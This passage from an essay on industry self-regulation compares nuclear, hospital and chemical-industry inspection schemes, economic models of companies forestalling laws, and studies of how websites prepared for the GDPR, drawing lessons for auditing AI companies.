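| What does failure cost? | Standing among peers, dearer insurance, possible NRC action | Medicare payments, unless the hospital passes a state survey | The certificate and its reputation |
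| Who sees the result? | INPO and other chief executives | The public sees who is accredited | The public sees who is certified |
| Are outcomes measured? | Yes, including shutdowns and output | Yes, by the government more than by accreditors | The certificate requires no proof of improvement |

Industry funds all three systems, so funding cannot explain why INPO has the strongest reputation. INPO's lack of competitors may matter more, because a utility that dislikes its verdict cannot hire another inspector, while a hospital or factory can. Kayfes's results suggest that competition between two hospital accreditors has not made either noticeably worse, though the comparison would not show it if both had become lenient together. People proposing independent AI auditors face the same choice between a single inspector and several competing ones.

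Making results public seems to matter less than one might expect. INPO keeps its grades from the public, but the people who see them understand them and would bear part of the cost of an accident. The public can look up whether a hospital is accredited, but learns little from this if most hospitals are. A drawback of INPO's secrecy is that outsiders have to trust the chief executives to act on the grades.

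Measuring the wrong outcome can be worse than measuring none. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, notes that the rig's operator, BP, had boasted of cutting injuries and spills by about 75 percent since 1999. In that period, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. BP had tracked and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls and sprains, but had neglected the maintenance and design that prevent explosions. A survey of the Deepwater Horizon crew about five weeks before the blowout rated the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, although 46 percent of respondents thought that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

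AI companies could easily make BP's mistake. They can count how often a model gives an offensive answer or invents a fact, but progress on those failures is weak evidence of progress on rare, catastrophic ones. Hospital researchers can compare deaths across millions of admissions, and nuclear operators agree on what counts as an emergency shutdown. AI has no agreed measure of catastrophic risk that an inspector could track. Without one, inspectors tend to fall back on checking whether policies and committees exist, which is roughly what hospital accreditors do even though hospital outcomes can be measured.

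Frontier AI companies look like good candidates for an INPO in one respect, because there are few of them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the Deepwater commission expected difficulty in copying INPO for the oil industry, partly because only 26 utilities owned all of America's nuclear sites. The commission also saw that an industry's reputation can depend on its worst member. It is less clear that AI companies are as exposed to each other's failures. No equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes them pay for one another's accidents, and a company might hope to win a disgraced rival's customers. They also compete through technical methods that they would have to reveal to a peer inspector.

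Nuclear utilities also need a government license to operate, and the NRC can shut their plants, as it did at Peach Bottom. American AI companies need no general federal license to release a model, although Schiff's MONITOR Act would require one. The Deepwater commission wanted industry inspection to supplement strong government oversight, and its co-chairman William Reilly said so before it had settled on recommendations. An AI inspectorate without government authority behind it would have to rely on reputation, customers and insurers. That would put it closer to the position of ISO 14001 in a country with weak environmental law.

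AI models also change quickly, which makes inspection harder. An INPO team that returns to a plant after two years usually finds the same reactor, while an AI company may have replaced its main model several times in that period. After more than four decades of work on large conventional reactors, INPO is still working out how to adapt its methods to small ones. Certifying a company's management system avoids this difficulty because the procedures can outlast any particular model, but an auditor who has checked them still does not know whether the current model is safe.

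## Chemical companies that cut pollution to keep laws away

Many manufacturers that released toxic chemicals in the late 1980s cut their releases, although they had no regulator comparable to the federal one that could shut American nuclear plants. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998, published in a law and economics journal in 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett reported that releases of 17 chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, when no regulation limited them. They explained the drop as an effort by companies to forestall future laws.

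A company that wants to prevent a pollution law has to offer the public some cut in pollution, but it gains very little if it cuts as much as the law would have required. Maxwell and colleagues built a model to show how a smaller cut could be enough to prevent the law.

### How a weaker cut can stop a stronger law

The model has three stages. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut, and they cannot reverse the cut later, for instance because they have built it into their equipment. Citizens then see how much the companies have cut and decide whether to pay the cost of organizing a campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and lawmakers may require further cuts. Finally, the companies make and sell their products under whatever standard results.

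Companies have a chance to prevent laws because organizing is hard for citizens, who have to learn what a chemical does to them, find others who care and agree on what to ask for. A small group of companies can do the equivalent with much less effort.

A numerical example, scaled up from a simpler model in Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, shows how this works. Suppose that lawmakers would require a cut of 50 tons, that citizens value each ton cut at $1 million, and that campaigning for the law would cost them $17 million. The law would then leave citizens $33 million better off. If the companies voluntarily cut 33 tons, citizens gain the same $33 million and have no reason to campaign. Suppose also that each further ton costs more to cut, so that the companies' total cost in millions of dollars is the square of the tonnage divided by 100. The voluntary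 cut would then cost them about $11 million, compared with $25 million under the law.

In this example the companies keep the whole saving. Citizens can gain too if the voluntary cut would make a campaign more productive. Companies that have already cut a lot will lobby harder against further cuts, and citizens will have less reason to lobby, so lawmakers will require less than they would have without the voluntary cut. But the voluntary and required cuts together may still exceed 50 tons. If they would total 54, the companies have to offer 37 tons to keep citizens from campaigning. If early action would instead lower the total to 45 tons, an offer of 28 is enough, and citizens end up worse off than if the companies had done nothing and a campaign had followed.

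| | Total cut if citizens campaign | Voluntary cut that prevents a campaign | Citizens' net gain | Companies' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary cut, so citizens campaign | 50 tons | – | $33m | $25m |
| Voluntary cut leaves the result of a campaign unchanged | 50 tons | 33 tons | $33m | $10.9m |
| Voluntary cut strengthens the result | 54 tons | 37 tons | $37m | $13.7m |
| Voluntary cut weakens the result | 45 tons | 28 tons | $28m | $7.8m |

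Maxwell and colleagues proved that companies and citizens both gain if neither side's lobbying much affects how well the other's works. They assumed this condition without testing it. Even where it holds, both sides are only better off than they would have been after a political fight. That is a low bar, because in the model such fights produce weaker rules than would be best for society, as each citizen is tempted to leave the lobbying to others.

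Companies are also tempted to leave the cutting to their rivals, so if they act separately, they can forestall a law only when a fairly small cut is enough. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that antitrust law should let an industry agree on pollution cuts. They also doubted that governments should always help citizens to organize. If a campaign costs more than citizens could gain from it, companies can do nothing without risking a law, and as campaigns become cheaper, companies have to cut more to prevent one. But once campaigns are very cheap, forestalling the law may cost companies nearly as much as obeying it, and they may prefer to spend their money fighting the law instead.

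### Releases of toxic chemicals and the threat of a law

A 1986 federal law made manufacturers report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, starting with their 1987 releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989. Citizens could now easily find out what a local factory released, so the model predicts larger voluntary cuts. Releases did fall sharply, but nobody had collected comparable data before 1987, so Maxwell and colleagues could not check whether the fall began with the reporting law.

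They compared states instead. They measured the threat of regulation by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents, reasoning that these people cared about pollution and were already organized. They measured pollution as releases of the 17 chemicals relative to the value of goods shipped by the seven industries that released most of them.

Pollution may itself affect where environmentalists live, which would distort a simple comparison. Maxwell and colleagues therefore predicted each state's environmental group membership from traits such as education and voting, and used the predicted figure to explain releases. One more member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate 0.018 lower, a drop of about 5 percent from the average of 0.357. That would be a large increase in membership, because the average state had only 2.2 members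 per thousand.

The effect is in the direction the model predicts, but it is small compared with the general decline in release rates, which fell by about 0.033 a year for reasons the comparison between states does not explain. The method also assumes that education and voting affect pollution only through conservation groups. This is doubtful because, for example, states with more graduates might have newer factories.

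Some companies may have cut their emissions to reassure investors, and not only because they feared a law. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Hamilton, which found that the stock value of reporting companies fell by $4.1 million on the day the first figures came out. They also cite a 1997 study by Konar and Cohen, which found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

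Saving money looks like a weaker motive than keeping laws away. Lyon (Cato Institute, 2003) described how Dow Chemical worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council to cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37 percent, saving $5.6 million a year. The council then invited 65 other companies to try something similar, and none accepted.

### When companies cannot tell how serious the threat is

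In the original model, companies know how much a campaign would cost and what it would achieve. Lyon and Maxwell relaxed both assumptions. In their version, a campaign leads to a bill that passes with probability p. With M as the cut that the bill would require and k as the cost of the campaign, citizens gain nothing by campaigning once the voluntary cut reaches

M − k/p.

The table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to the 50-ton bill, with a $5 million campaign, to show whether companies do more as a law becomes more likely.

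| Chance that the bill passes | Voluntary cut that prevents a campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Companies' best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None needed | $0 | $0 | Do nothing |
| 15% | 17 tons | $2.8m | $3.75m | Cut |
| 50% | 40 tons | $16m | $12.5m | Do nothing |
| 90% | 44 tons | $19.8m | $22.5m | Cut |

When the bill has a 15 percent chance of passing, a modest cut is enough to dissuade citizens from a campaign that would probably fail. At 50 percent, citizens would give up the campaign only for a much larger cut, so companies do better to gamble on the bill's defeat. At 90 percent, that gamble is too risky. Lyon and Maxwell suggested that an industry might therefore act early on an issue, hold back as pressure built, and act again when a law was close. A regulator who watched only the middle period could wrongly conclude that a stronger threat had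 made companies less cooperative.

Companies may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost, which can lead them to cut pollution by more or by less. Lyon and Maxwell set the chance of passage at 90 percent and the expected cost of a campaign at $17 million in the units used here. If companies were sure of that cost, they would cut about 31 tons. If $12 million, $17 million and $22 million were equally likely, they would cut about 37 tons, enough to deter even the cheapest campaign. But if the equally likely costs were zero, $5 million and $10 million, they would cut 39 tons, compared with 44 if they were sure of the $5 million average. Deterring a campaign that costs nothing would take the full 50 tons, so they would cut less and hope that a campaign turned out to be expensive.

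Lyon and Maxwell got these results from simulations and did not test them on real companies. The results could still explain why companies sometimes act when a law seems distant. American companies pledged to cut greenhouse gases while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits, and AI companies made commitments to the White House while Congress was deadlocked.

### Responsible Care and the companies that joined it

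In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, responded with an environmental and safety code called Responsible Care and required members to adopt it. According to Lyon, one of the program's key aims was to forestall "excessive government intervention." Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, wrote that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust.

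The program solved part of the coordination problem, since members had to accept its codes to stay in the association. Its requirements for results were much weaker. The six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose the target and the method, so using less office paper might have met the requirement. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. The association had not expelled any member for poor performance when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the best-known study of the program.

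King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Members of Responsible Care tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than comparable companies. A heavy polluter could benefit more from other companies' advice, but it could also point to the code after an accident as proof that it had not been negligent.

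Membership did not make companies improve faster. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved somewhat more slowly than comparable nonmembers. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. In a separate analysis of total emissions that included the years before the program, nonmembers' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by about 2. This gap remained when King and Lenox compared each company with itself.

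The evidence that members did worse than nonmembers is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirty at the start, or they may already have made the easy cuts. The codes also covered more than emissions, and King and Lenox did not measure accidents or worker safety. A comparison between members and nonmembers also cannot detect a benefit that reached both. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent over the period, and Responsible Care may have contributed by asking members to check on suppliers and customers, or by drawing critics' attention to companies outside the program.

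All members adopted the same codes, so their environmental policies had to become more alike, but their emissions showed no shared improvement. This is a weakness in the forestalling model, which assumes that companies make real cuts that citizens can observe. Responsible Care gave companies something to show the public whether or not they had cut anything. For example, Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 report that Union Carbide, the owner of the Bhopal plant, had invoked Responsible Care as a reason not to adopt stricter environmental practices.

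The industry later changed the program. In its reply to the research, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. According to a federal report that King cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox helped improve the program. King argued that effective programs need pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, along with impartial checks on whether members comply.

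### The dispute over the 33/50 program

In February 1991, the EPA started its own voluntary program, asking companies to cut their releases of the same 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Participants received favorable publicity and some technical help. Companies faced no penalty for declining to join or for missing the goals.

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other chemicals that companies had to report fell by 22 percent. Maxwell and colleagues note that critics still accused the EPA of overstating the program's results. The critics have a fair argument, because the program measured cuts from 1988, so cuts that companies made in 1989 and 1990, before the program existed, counted toward its goals.

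Comparing the two groups of chemicals from 1991 onward avoids this problem, but the EPA had picked the 17 for special attention. Companies may have found them easier to replace or may have expected the agency to regulate them first. Either reason could explain the gap of 20 percentage points, as could the publicity and technical help. Maxwell and colleagues leaned toward the threat of regulation, suggesting that the program had signaled tougher federal rules to come.

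Lyon's article for the Cato Institute makes that reading harder to accept. Lyon argues that American agencies tend to create voluntary programs when political resistance has made stronger measures impossible. For example, the Clinton administration floated energy taxes in early 1993, gave up by June because of opposition, and later that year presented a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programs. Companies that see such a program may reasonably conclude that a law has become less likely. Lyon also warns that if companies expect a subsidized program to follow a bill's defeat, they have more reason to fight the bill and less reason to cut pollution beforehand.

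### Do voluntary programs reduce support for a law?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments to test whether voluntary action by companies reduces demand for environmental laws, which pollution data can't show. The experiments involved voters, activists (recruited with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organization) and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

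The result for activists is the most striking, since one might expect them to be the hardest to satisfy. Malhotra, writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), suggested that companies use such programs to persuade people that the companies are solving the problem themselves and that a costly law is unnecessary. This differs a little from the worked example above, in which citizens still want the law but do not think it is worth a campaign. Stating an opinion in an experiment takes almost no effort, so the effort of organizing is unlikely to explain the result. People apparently saw less need for a law once companies had acted, an effect that the full model of Maxwell and colleagues also includes.

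The importance of full participation supports another part of the model. If one large company stays out, its rivals get less political protection for the money they spend on cutting pollution, so an industry has good reason to act through a trade association. The need for full participation also helps explain why an association might prefer a lenient code that all members will accept to a strict one that some would reject.

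The experiments measured attitudes, and support for a law can drop without a bill being defeated. In a real dispute, opponents can point out that a program is weak, and an accident can undo years of reassurance. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that any public benefit from forestalling a law depends on companies making a genuine effort, which Responsible Care did not require them to prove.

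### Companies that want the law

Real companies differ, and some act early because they want a law that hurts their rivals more than themselves. Maxwell and colleagues deliberately left this important motive out of their model. All the companies in it are identical and no new ones can enter the market, so none of them can gain by lobbying for such a law.

Lyon's main example is DuPont, once the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. By the 1970s its patents had expired and profit margins were low. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 international agreement, called for a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 1999. After stronger evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop producing CFCs by 1999 and sped up its research into substitutes. In June 1990, governments changed the agreement to require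 a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont gained more from the change than any other company because it had a substantial lead in making substitutes.

DuPont's promise was persuasive because it was costly to make. A company that only says a strict standard is affordable might be wrong or lying, but one that commits to the standard gives regulators better evidence. Lyon thought the environmental benefits of phasing out CFCs probably outweighed any harm to competition. He was less confident about other cases, because a regulator that mainly wants to help a domestic company could use the same kind of evidence to justify a rule that raises prices and does little for the environment.

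The same motive may also have led some companies to cut greenhouse gases before any law required it. The aluminum producer Alcoa had reduced its emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level, and it testified in favor of a mandatory climate law that would give companies credit for past cuts. Other companies in energy-intensive industries fiercely opposed any such law. Lyon therefore doubted that American industry was trying to forestall climate regulation. Forestalling works best when a whole industry acts together, and a company that expects to profit from the law has a strong reason to support it even if others don't.

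## Preparing for the GDPR, 2016 to 2018

The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care could still hope that no new law would come, but from 2016 companies that handled Europeans' personal data knew that one was coming. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that year, four years after the first proposal, and it applied from 25 May 2018. It covers any organization that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behavior there, wherever the organization is based. Personal data includes online identifiers, such as IP addresses, and organizations need a legal basis for using it, such as the person's consent or their own "legitimate interests". Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) note in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets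 for Data* that earlier maximum fines typically ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country.

Companies therefore knew the date, the text and the penalty, but the meaning of many terms was still unclear. A website owner could not tell from the law whether measuring visitors' behavior was a legitimate interest or required their consent. Whether a foreign site targeted Europeans depended on clues such as its language, currency and marketing, and the EU's data protection board clarified this only in November 2018, six months after the deadline. Courts usually need several years to settle such questions.

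### What companies had to build

Much of the preparation happened out of public view. A company cannot correct or erase someone's data on request unless it knows what it holds, so it first had to make an inventory. It also had to assess risky uses of data, prepare to report breaches and, in some cases, appoint a data protection officer. It had to review its contracts too, because a website must make sure that the outside firms processing its visitors' data follow the GDPR. The European Court of Justice has held that a site can share responsibility even when it cannot control which data the outside firm receives.

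Peukert and colleagues cite industry estimates that this work cost 350 large British companies $1.1 billion and the American Fortune 500 $7.8 billion. Spending this much suggests that companies took the law seriously, but it isn't evidence that they used less data.

Most of the evidence concerns privacy policies, cookie notices and tracking, because outsiders can inspect a company's website but not its data inventory. Websites are probably a hard test of the law, since many rely on advertising that depends on personal data. Companies with less to lose from complying may have changed more.

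### Half the policies changed in the last month

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 EU countries from January to October 2018. Some sites were popular in several countries, so the total was 6,759. The researchers used software to search each site for a privacy policy and looked by hand where the software failed.

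The share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6 percent in January to 84.5 percent just after the deadline, but gained only about one more point by October. The share rose most in countries where policies had been rare. In Latvia, which had the lowest share, it went from 59.9 to 75.6 percent, while in Britain, which had the highest, it went from 95.5 to 97.2. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 22. Documents converged, but only in the basic sense that more sites had a policy at all.

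Companies had two years to prepare, yet half of the sites updated their policies in the month before the deadline. More than 60 percent had changed nothing in 2016 or 2017. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policies since early 2016 updated them in June 2018, after the law began to apply. The figures for 2016 and 2017 are rougher because they rely on the Internet Archive, which had saved copies of only some of the policies.

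The rush looks bigger in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's press release, *How the General Data Protection Regulation has affected the web*, where about 74 percent of sites did not amend their policies until shortly before 25 May. The closest figure in the paper is 72.6 percent, the share of existing policies that changed at some point between January and June. Some of those had also changed earlier, so "half, in the last month" is the safer summary. The press release's count of 6,357 sites is the number in the paper's before-and-after comparison, which excluded sites that were offline during a scan. The paper's abstract has 6,579, apparently a slip for 6,759.

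### Longer policies, and slightly better ones

A privacy policy can change without telling people more. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared old and new versions of 6,278 English-language policies, saved between January 2016 and May 2019. The policies came from two overlapping sets of sites, one popular in EU countries and the other popular worldwide. Software trained on expert-labeled policies checked each version for seven items on the British regulator's GDPR checklist, such as whether the policy told people of their right to see their data. It also scored how specific each policy was on eight points, including what kinds of data the company collected.

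| | EU set | Worldwide set |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before | 1,936 words | 1,709 words |
| Average length after | 2,621 words | 2,140 words |
| Policies that began to meet a checklist item | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Policies that stopped meeting it | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Policies that met it afterwards | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| Policies that became more specific | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Policies that became less specific | 22.7% | 17.8% |

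The percentages are averages across the checklist items or the points on specificity. Policies improved overall, but much less than their extra length might suggest. For every three EU policies that began to meet an item, two stopped meeting it. The New York Times added a promise to warn users at least 30 days before an important change in how it used their data, while OnlyFans dropped a promise to notify users of such changes.

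Some of these gains and losses are probably reading errors by the software, which disagreed with human experts on 21 percent of the checklist items, though the experts disagreed with each other nearly as often. Such errors should affect old and new versions about equally, so the net gain of roughly 5 percentage points in the EU set is more reliable than either the gains or the losses alone.

Coverage improved most where policies had been weakest. Many more policies now discussed how long the company kept data, how people could see or delete their data, and how the company treated special groups such as children. But more than 58 percent of the policies that had improved their coverage of data retention were still not fully specific about it. Linden and colleagues asked 470 people to judge screenshots of policies without reading them. The new EU policies looked slightly more attractive and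 simpler than the old ones, but the worldwide set showed no clear change. Sentences remained long, averaging about 50 words in the EU set, although the GDPR requires clear and plain language.

### Cookie notices spread faster than choices

Cookie notices were the change most visible to ordinary visitors. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the visitor's browser, for example to remember a shopping cart. Outside companies can also use cookies to recognize the same person across many sites. EU law had required consent for most cookies since 2009, but when regulators checked sites in eight countries in 2015, about a quarter gave no information about cookies.

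As the GDPR deadline approached, Degeling and colleagues found that the share of sites with a notice rose from 46.1 percent in January 2018 to 62.1 percent at the end of May. On sites with Irish web addresses, the share rose from 17.3 to 87.5 percent.

Many of the notices gave visitors no real choice. Some only announced that the site used cookies, and others treated continued reading as consent, though regulators had already said it was not. Degeling and colleagues found just 37 sites that had stopped tracking visitors until they explicitly agreed. Another 73 had a cookie notice but no privacy policy. A major American television network had classified Google's advertising cookies as necessary for its website to work, which would exempt them from the consent requirement.

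A site that wanted to obey the law could find that no available tool let it do so fully, so it would be unfair to call all of this theater. For security reasons, browsers prevent a website from deleting another company's cookies. If a visitor withdrew consent, the site needed that company's cooperation, and some companies did not offer it.

The shared tools also made notices similar in ways that had little to do with visitors' needs. Just before the deadline, IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, released a common system for recording consent. By default, it listed every participating advertising company (460 by December 2018). Degeling and colleagues checked 24 sites that used the system, and only two had shortened the list.

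### Trackers fell at the deadline and then came back

Any change in companies' conduct is easier to see in the trackers they put on their sites. A tracker is software from an outside vendor that collects data about a site's visitors while it sells advertising space, counts visitors or adds features such as a "share" button. Researchers can count the vendors on each site because the visitor's browser has to contact them, but the count does not measure how much data each vendor collects.

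In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018 and found that their use of outside vendors fell by about 15 percent in the week after the deadline. They scanned the sites as if visiting from France. The table, from a 2022 draft of the study, shows the average number of vendors per site.

| Type of vendor | Just before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
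|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Hosting | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Audience measurement | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Social media | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

About three quarters of the drop happened between a scan on 23 and 24 May and the next one, which began on 25 May. Johnson and colleagues looked for earlier cuts in separate data on 1,322 of the same sites and found almost none. The number of vendors was flat from March to April and fell by less than 1 percent in May, which included the first week of the new law. Sites therefore made practically no cuts to trackers in advance, although the rule was certain and its date had been public for two years.

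Lost advertising revenue is the likely reason. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which the price of an advertisement fell by half when the advertiser could not use cookies to identify the visitor. A data inventory is largely a one-time expense, but removing trackers reduces revenue every day. A site that dropped its trackers in 2016 would have lost two years of the extra revenue they brought in without avoiding any fine. When a control reduces revenue for as long as it is in place, waiting until the last day is the cheapest option, even if the rule is sure to come.

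By the end of 2018, the average number of vendors had returned to its starting level, though the number of advertising vendors was still about 6 percent lower. About two thirds of the connections that sites cut in the first week were still missing, and most of the recovery came from vendors that were new to the site. Vendor numbers had grown by 6 percent in the year before the deadline. If that growth had continued without the GDPR, the average site would have had about 15 vendors, so a small part of the reduction may have lasted.

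Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, found a larger lasting effect. They compared 294 publishers, some subject to the GDPR and some not, from May 2017 to December 2019. Tracking increased in both groups, but less where the GDPR applied. They estimated that publishers subject to the GDPR had about four fewer trackers each, or 15 percent, than they would have had without it. A return to the old level of tracking can hide a real effect if tracking would otherwise have kept growing. But the sample is small, and the method assumes that tracking would have grown at the same pace in both groups without the GDPR.

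The two studies also disagree about advertising. Johnson and colleagues found that advertising had the most lasting cuts among the large categories, while Miller and colleagues found that the law had a limited effect on advertising trackers and worked best against trackers that collected and shared personal data. The studies used different samples and sorted trackers differently, so it is hard to say which is right.

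Other studies found less change in tracking. Degeling and colleagues saw no significant change between January and June 2018, perhaps because they missed the low point in the days just after the deadline. *Clash of the Trackers* (2019) cites a study of 1,200 popular European sites that also found no significant overall change. Hu and Sastry (2019), in *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR*, found that the average number of outside companies on leading sites dropped by more than 10 percent. But they found no lasting fall in the number of outside companies' cookies in a year of browsing by 16 people in Britain and China. Visitors who accepted the default settings on a site that offered choices typically ended up with more cookies than on sites that offered no choices, possibly because sites that tracked heavily had more reason to ask.

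Companies seemed to share less data behind the scenes after the GDPR. *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018) measured cookie syncing, in which advertising companies match their separate codes for the same person. Syncing fell, although the advertising system continued to work in the same way.

### Fines came two and a half years later

Weak enforcement probably explains part of the recovery in trackers. EU regulators repeatedly criticized the industry's practices but issued no fines over them until the end of 2020, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for their use of cookies. In a survey that year, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Johnson and colleagues write that the industry established its own norms in the meantime. Sites commonly loaded trackers before visitors consented, and the practice continued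 despite regulators' objections.

Johnson and colleagues could not measure how likely website owners thought a fine was, so they offer this explanation cautiously. But vendor numbers fell again around two later events that made penalties look more likely: the release of a stricter version of the industry's consent system in fall 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021.

Sites did become more alike in their choice of vendors, which lawmakers had not intended. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. A standard measure of market concentration rose 17 percent in the first week. It fell back by the end of the year, except in advertising, where it stayed about 6 percent higher. Website owners may have thought that large vendors offered a better product, or that using one would draw regulators' attention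 away from their own sites.

### How far the practices spread outside Europe

Global companies can apply EU rules to everyone or only to Europeans. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) describes the GDPR as often functioning as a worldwide standard, because multinational companies use EU-level protections across their operations to avoid running several systems. Changes in privacy policies fit this fairly well. After the GDPR, the worldwide set of policies that Linden and colleagues studied met the British checklist almost as often as the EU set did.

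The GDPR had only a small, brief effect on tracking by websites that didn't target Europeans. Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites with scans from California, so they saw what an American visitor would see. When the GDPR took effect, sites aimed at Europeans cut their requests to outside companies by 8.1 percent, and sites aimed at other audiences cut theirs by 2.4 percent. The second group was largely free to ignore the law, so its cut is evidence that the law's influence went beyond its legal reach. But those sites returned to their earlier level within four months. Based on the trend, sites aimed at Europeans were projected to return to theirs after 22 months.

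Many sites also treated visitors differently by location. Three months after the deadline, Johnson and colleagues scanned the same sites as a French and as an American visitor, and the American encountered 1.4 more vendors on average. *Beyond the Front Page* (2020) reports that in one test, around half of the sites set a cookie for a visitor from outside the EU but not for one from inside it.

The GDPR changed companies' privacy policies outside Europe more than it changed their conduct there. This may be because a company saves money by keeping one policy worldwide but would lose advertising revenue by changing how it treats Americans, whom the law does not protect.

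The way the fine was calculated also mattered. Sites with only a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Both risked fines of up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue, but the first group earned little of that revenue in Europe and so had less reason to take the risk. A few sites, including those of the Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times, blocked European visitors altogether. Johnson and colleagues found only 42 such sites among the 27,000 they studied.

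### Did vague rules make privacy officers stronger?

Website scans cannot show who won the arguments inside companies. Researchers who interviewed the people involved disagree widely about what an open-ended privacy law does.

Before the GDPR, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found that privacy officers had the most influence in the United States and Germany. The main American privacy regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, relied on a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Executives could not look up exactly what the ban required, so they needed someone who could anticipate what regulators and customers would object to. In France and Spain, where privacy work centered more on meeting formal legal requirements, the officers had less say in business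 decisions.

Ari Waldman, who applied Edelman's theory to privacy law, thought the same vagueness made symbolic compliance possible. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021), he drew on interviews with engineers, lawyers and privacy staff to argue that companies offered policies, assessments and privacy offices as proof that they obeyed the law, and treated privacy mainly as a legal risk to themselves. Software vendors sold them tools that reduced the law to the parts a program could handle. Engineers often designed products with little involvement from the privacy office. Waldman expected regulators and courts to come to accept these structures as compliance, a process called legal endogeneity.

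The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they draw on interviews with different people, and an officer can have the chief executive's attention but still have little effect on what the engineers build. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation for leadership, who were not typical and had some reason to describe their jobs as important. The engineers Waldman interviewed were better placed to know whether the officers' influence reached the product, though interviews cannot show how often it failed to.

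For websites in 2018, the evidence mostly favors Waldman. Notices and policies multiplied while tracking recovered, and many common consent tools did not meet the law's requirements. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that privacy officers gain power because executives fear a regulator that may act. Websites in 2018 were not a fair test of that argument, since European regulators were not yet fining anyone in this industry. When the French regulator later issued fines for widespread cookie practices, it departed from the last step of Waldman's account, in which regulators accept such practices as the meaning of the law.

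### What a date and a text added

Companies had reason to expect stricter privacy rules from 2012, when the GDPR was first proposed, but for most of the next six years few popular websites made changes that visitors could see. Thousands then acted within the same few weeks because of the fixed deadline of 25 May 2018. The deadline also reduced the disadvantage of going first, because a site that removed trackers that day did so alongside its competitors.

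Companies could copy wording from the GDPR's published text. Between January and May 2018, the share of privacy policies that mentioned "legitimate interest" rose from 7 to 19.2 percent, and about 9 percent more policies mentioned a data protection officer. Software companies could also build products to meet the legal requirements, and use of privacy compliance vendors more than doubled during the year but remained rare.

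A legal text and a deadline were probably not enough by themselves to make organizations prepare. The 2009 cookie rule had both, but its penalties were much smaller than the GDPR's, and many sites ignored it. The GDPR introduced large fines, new wording and a deadline together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

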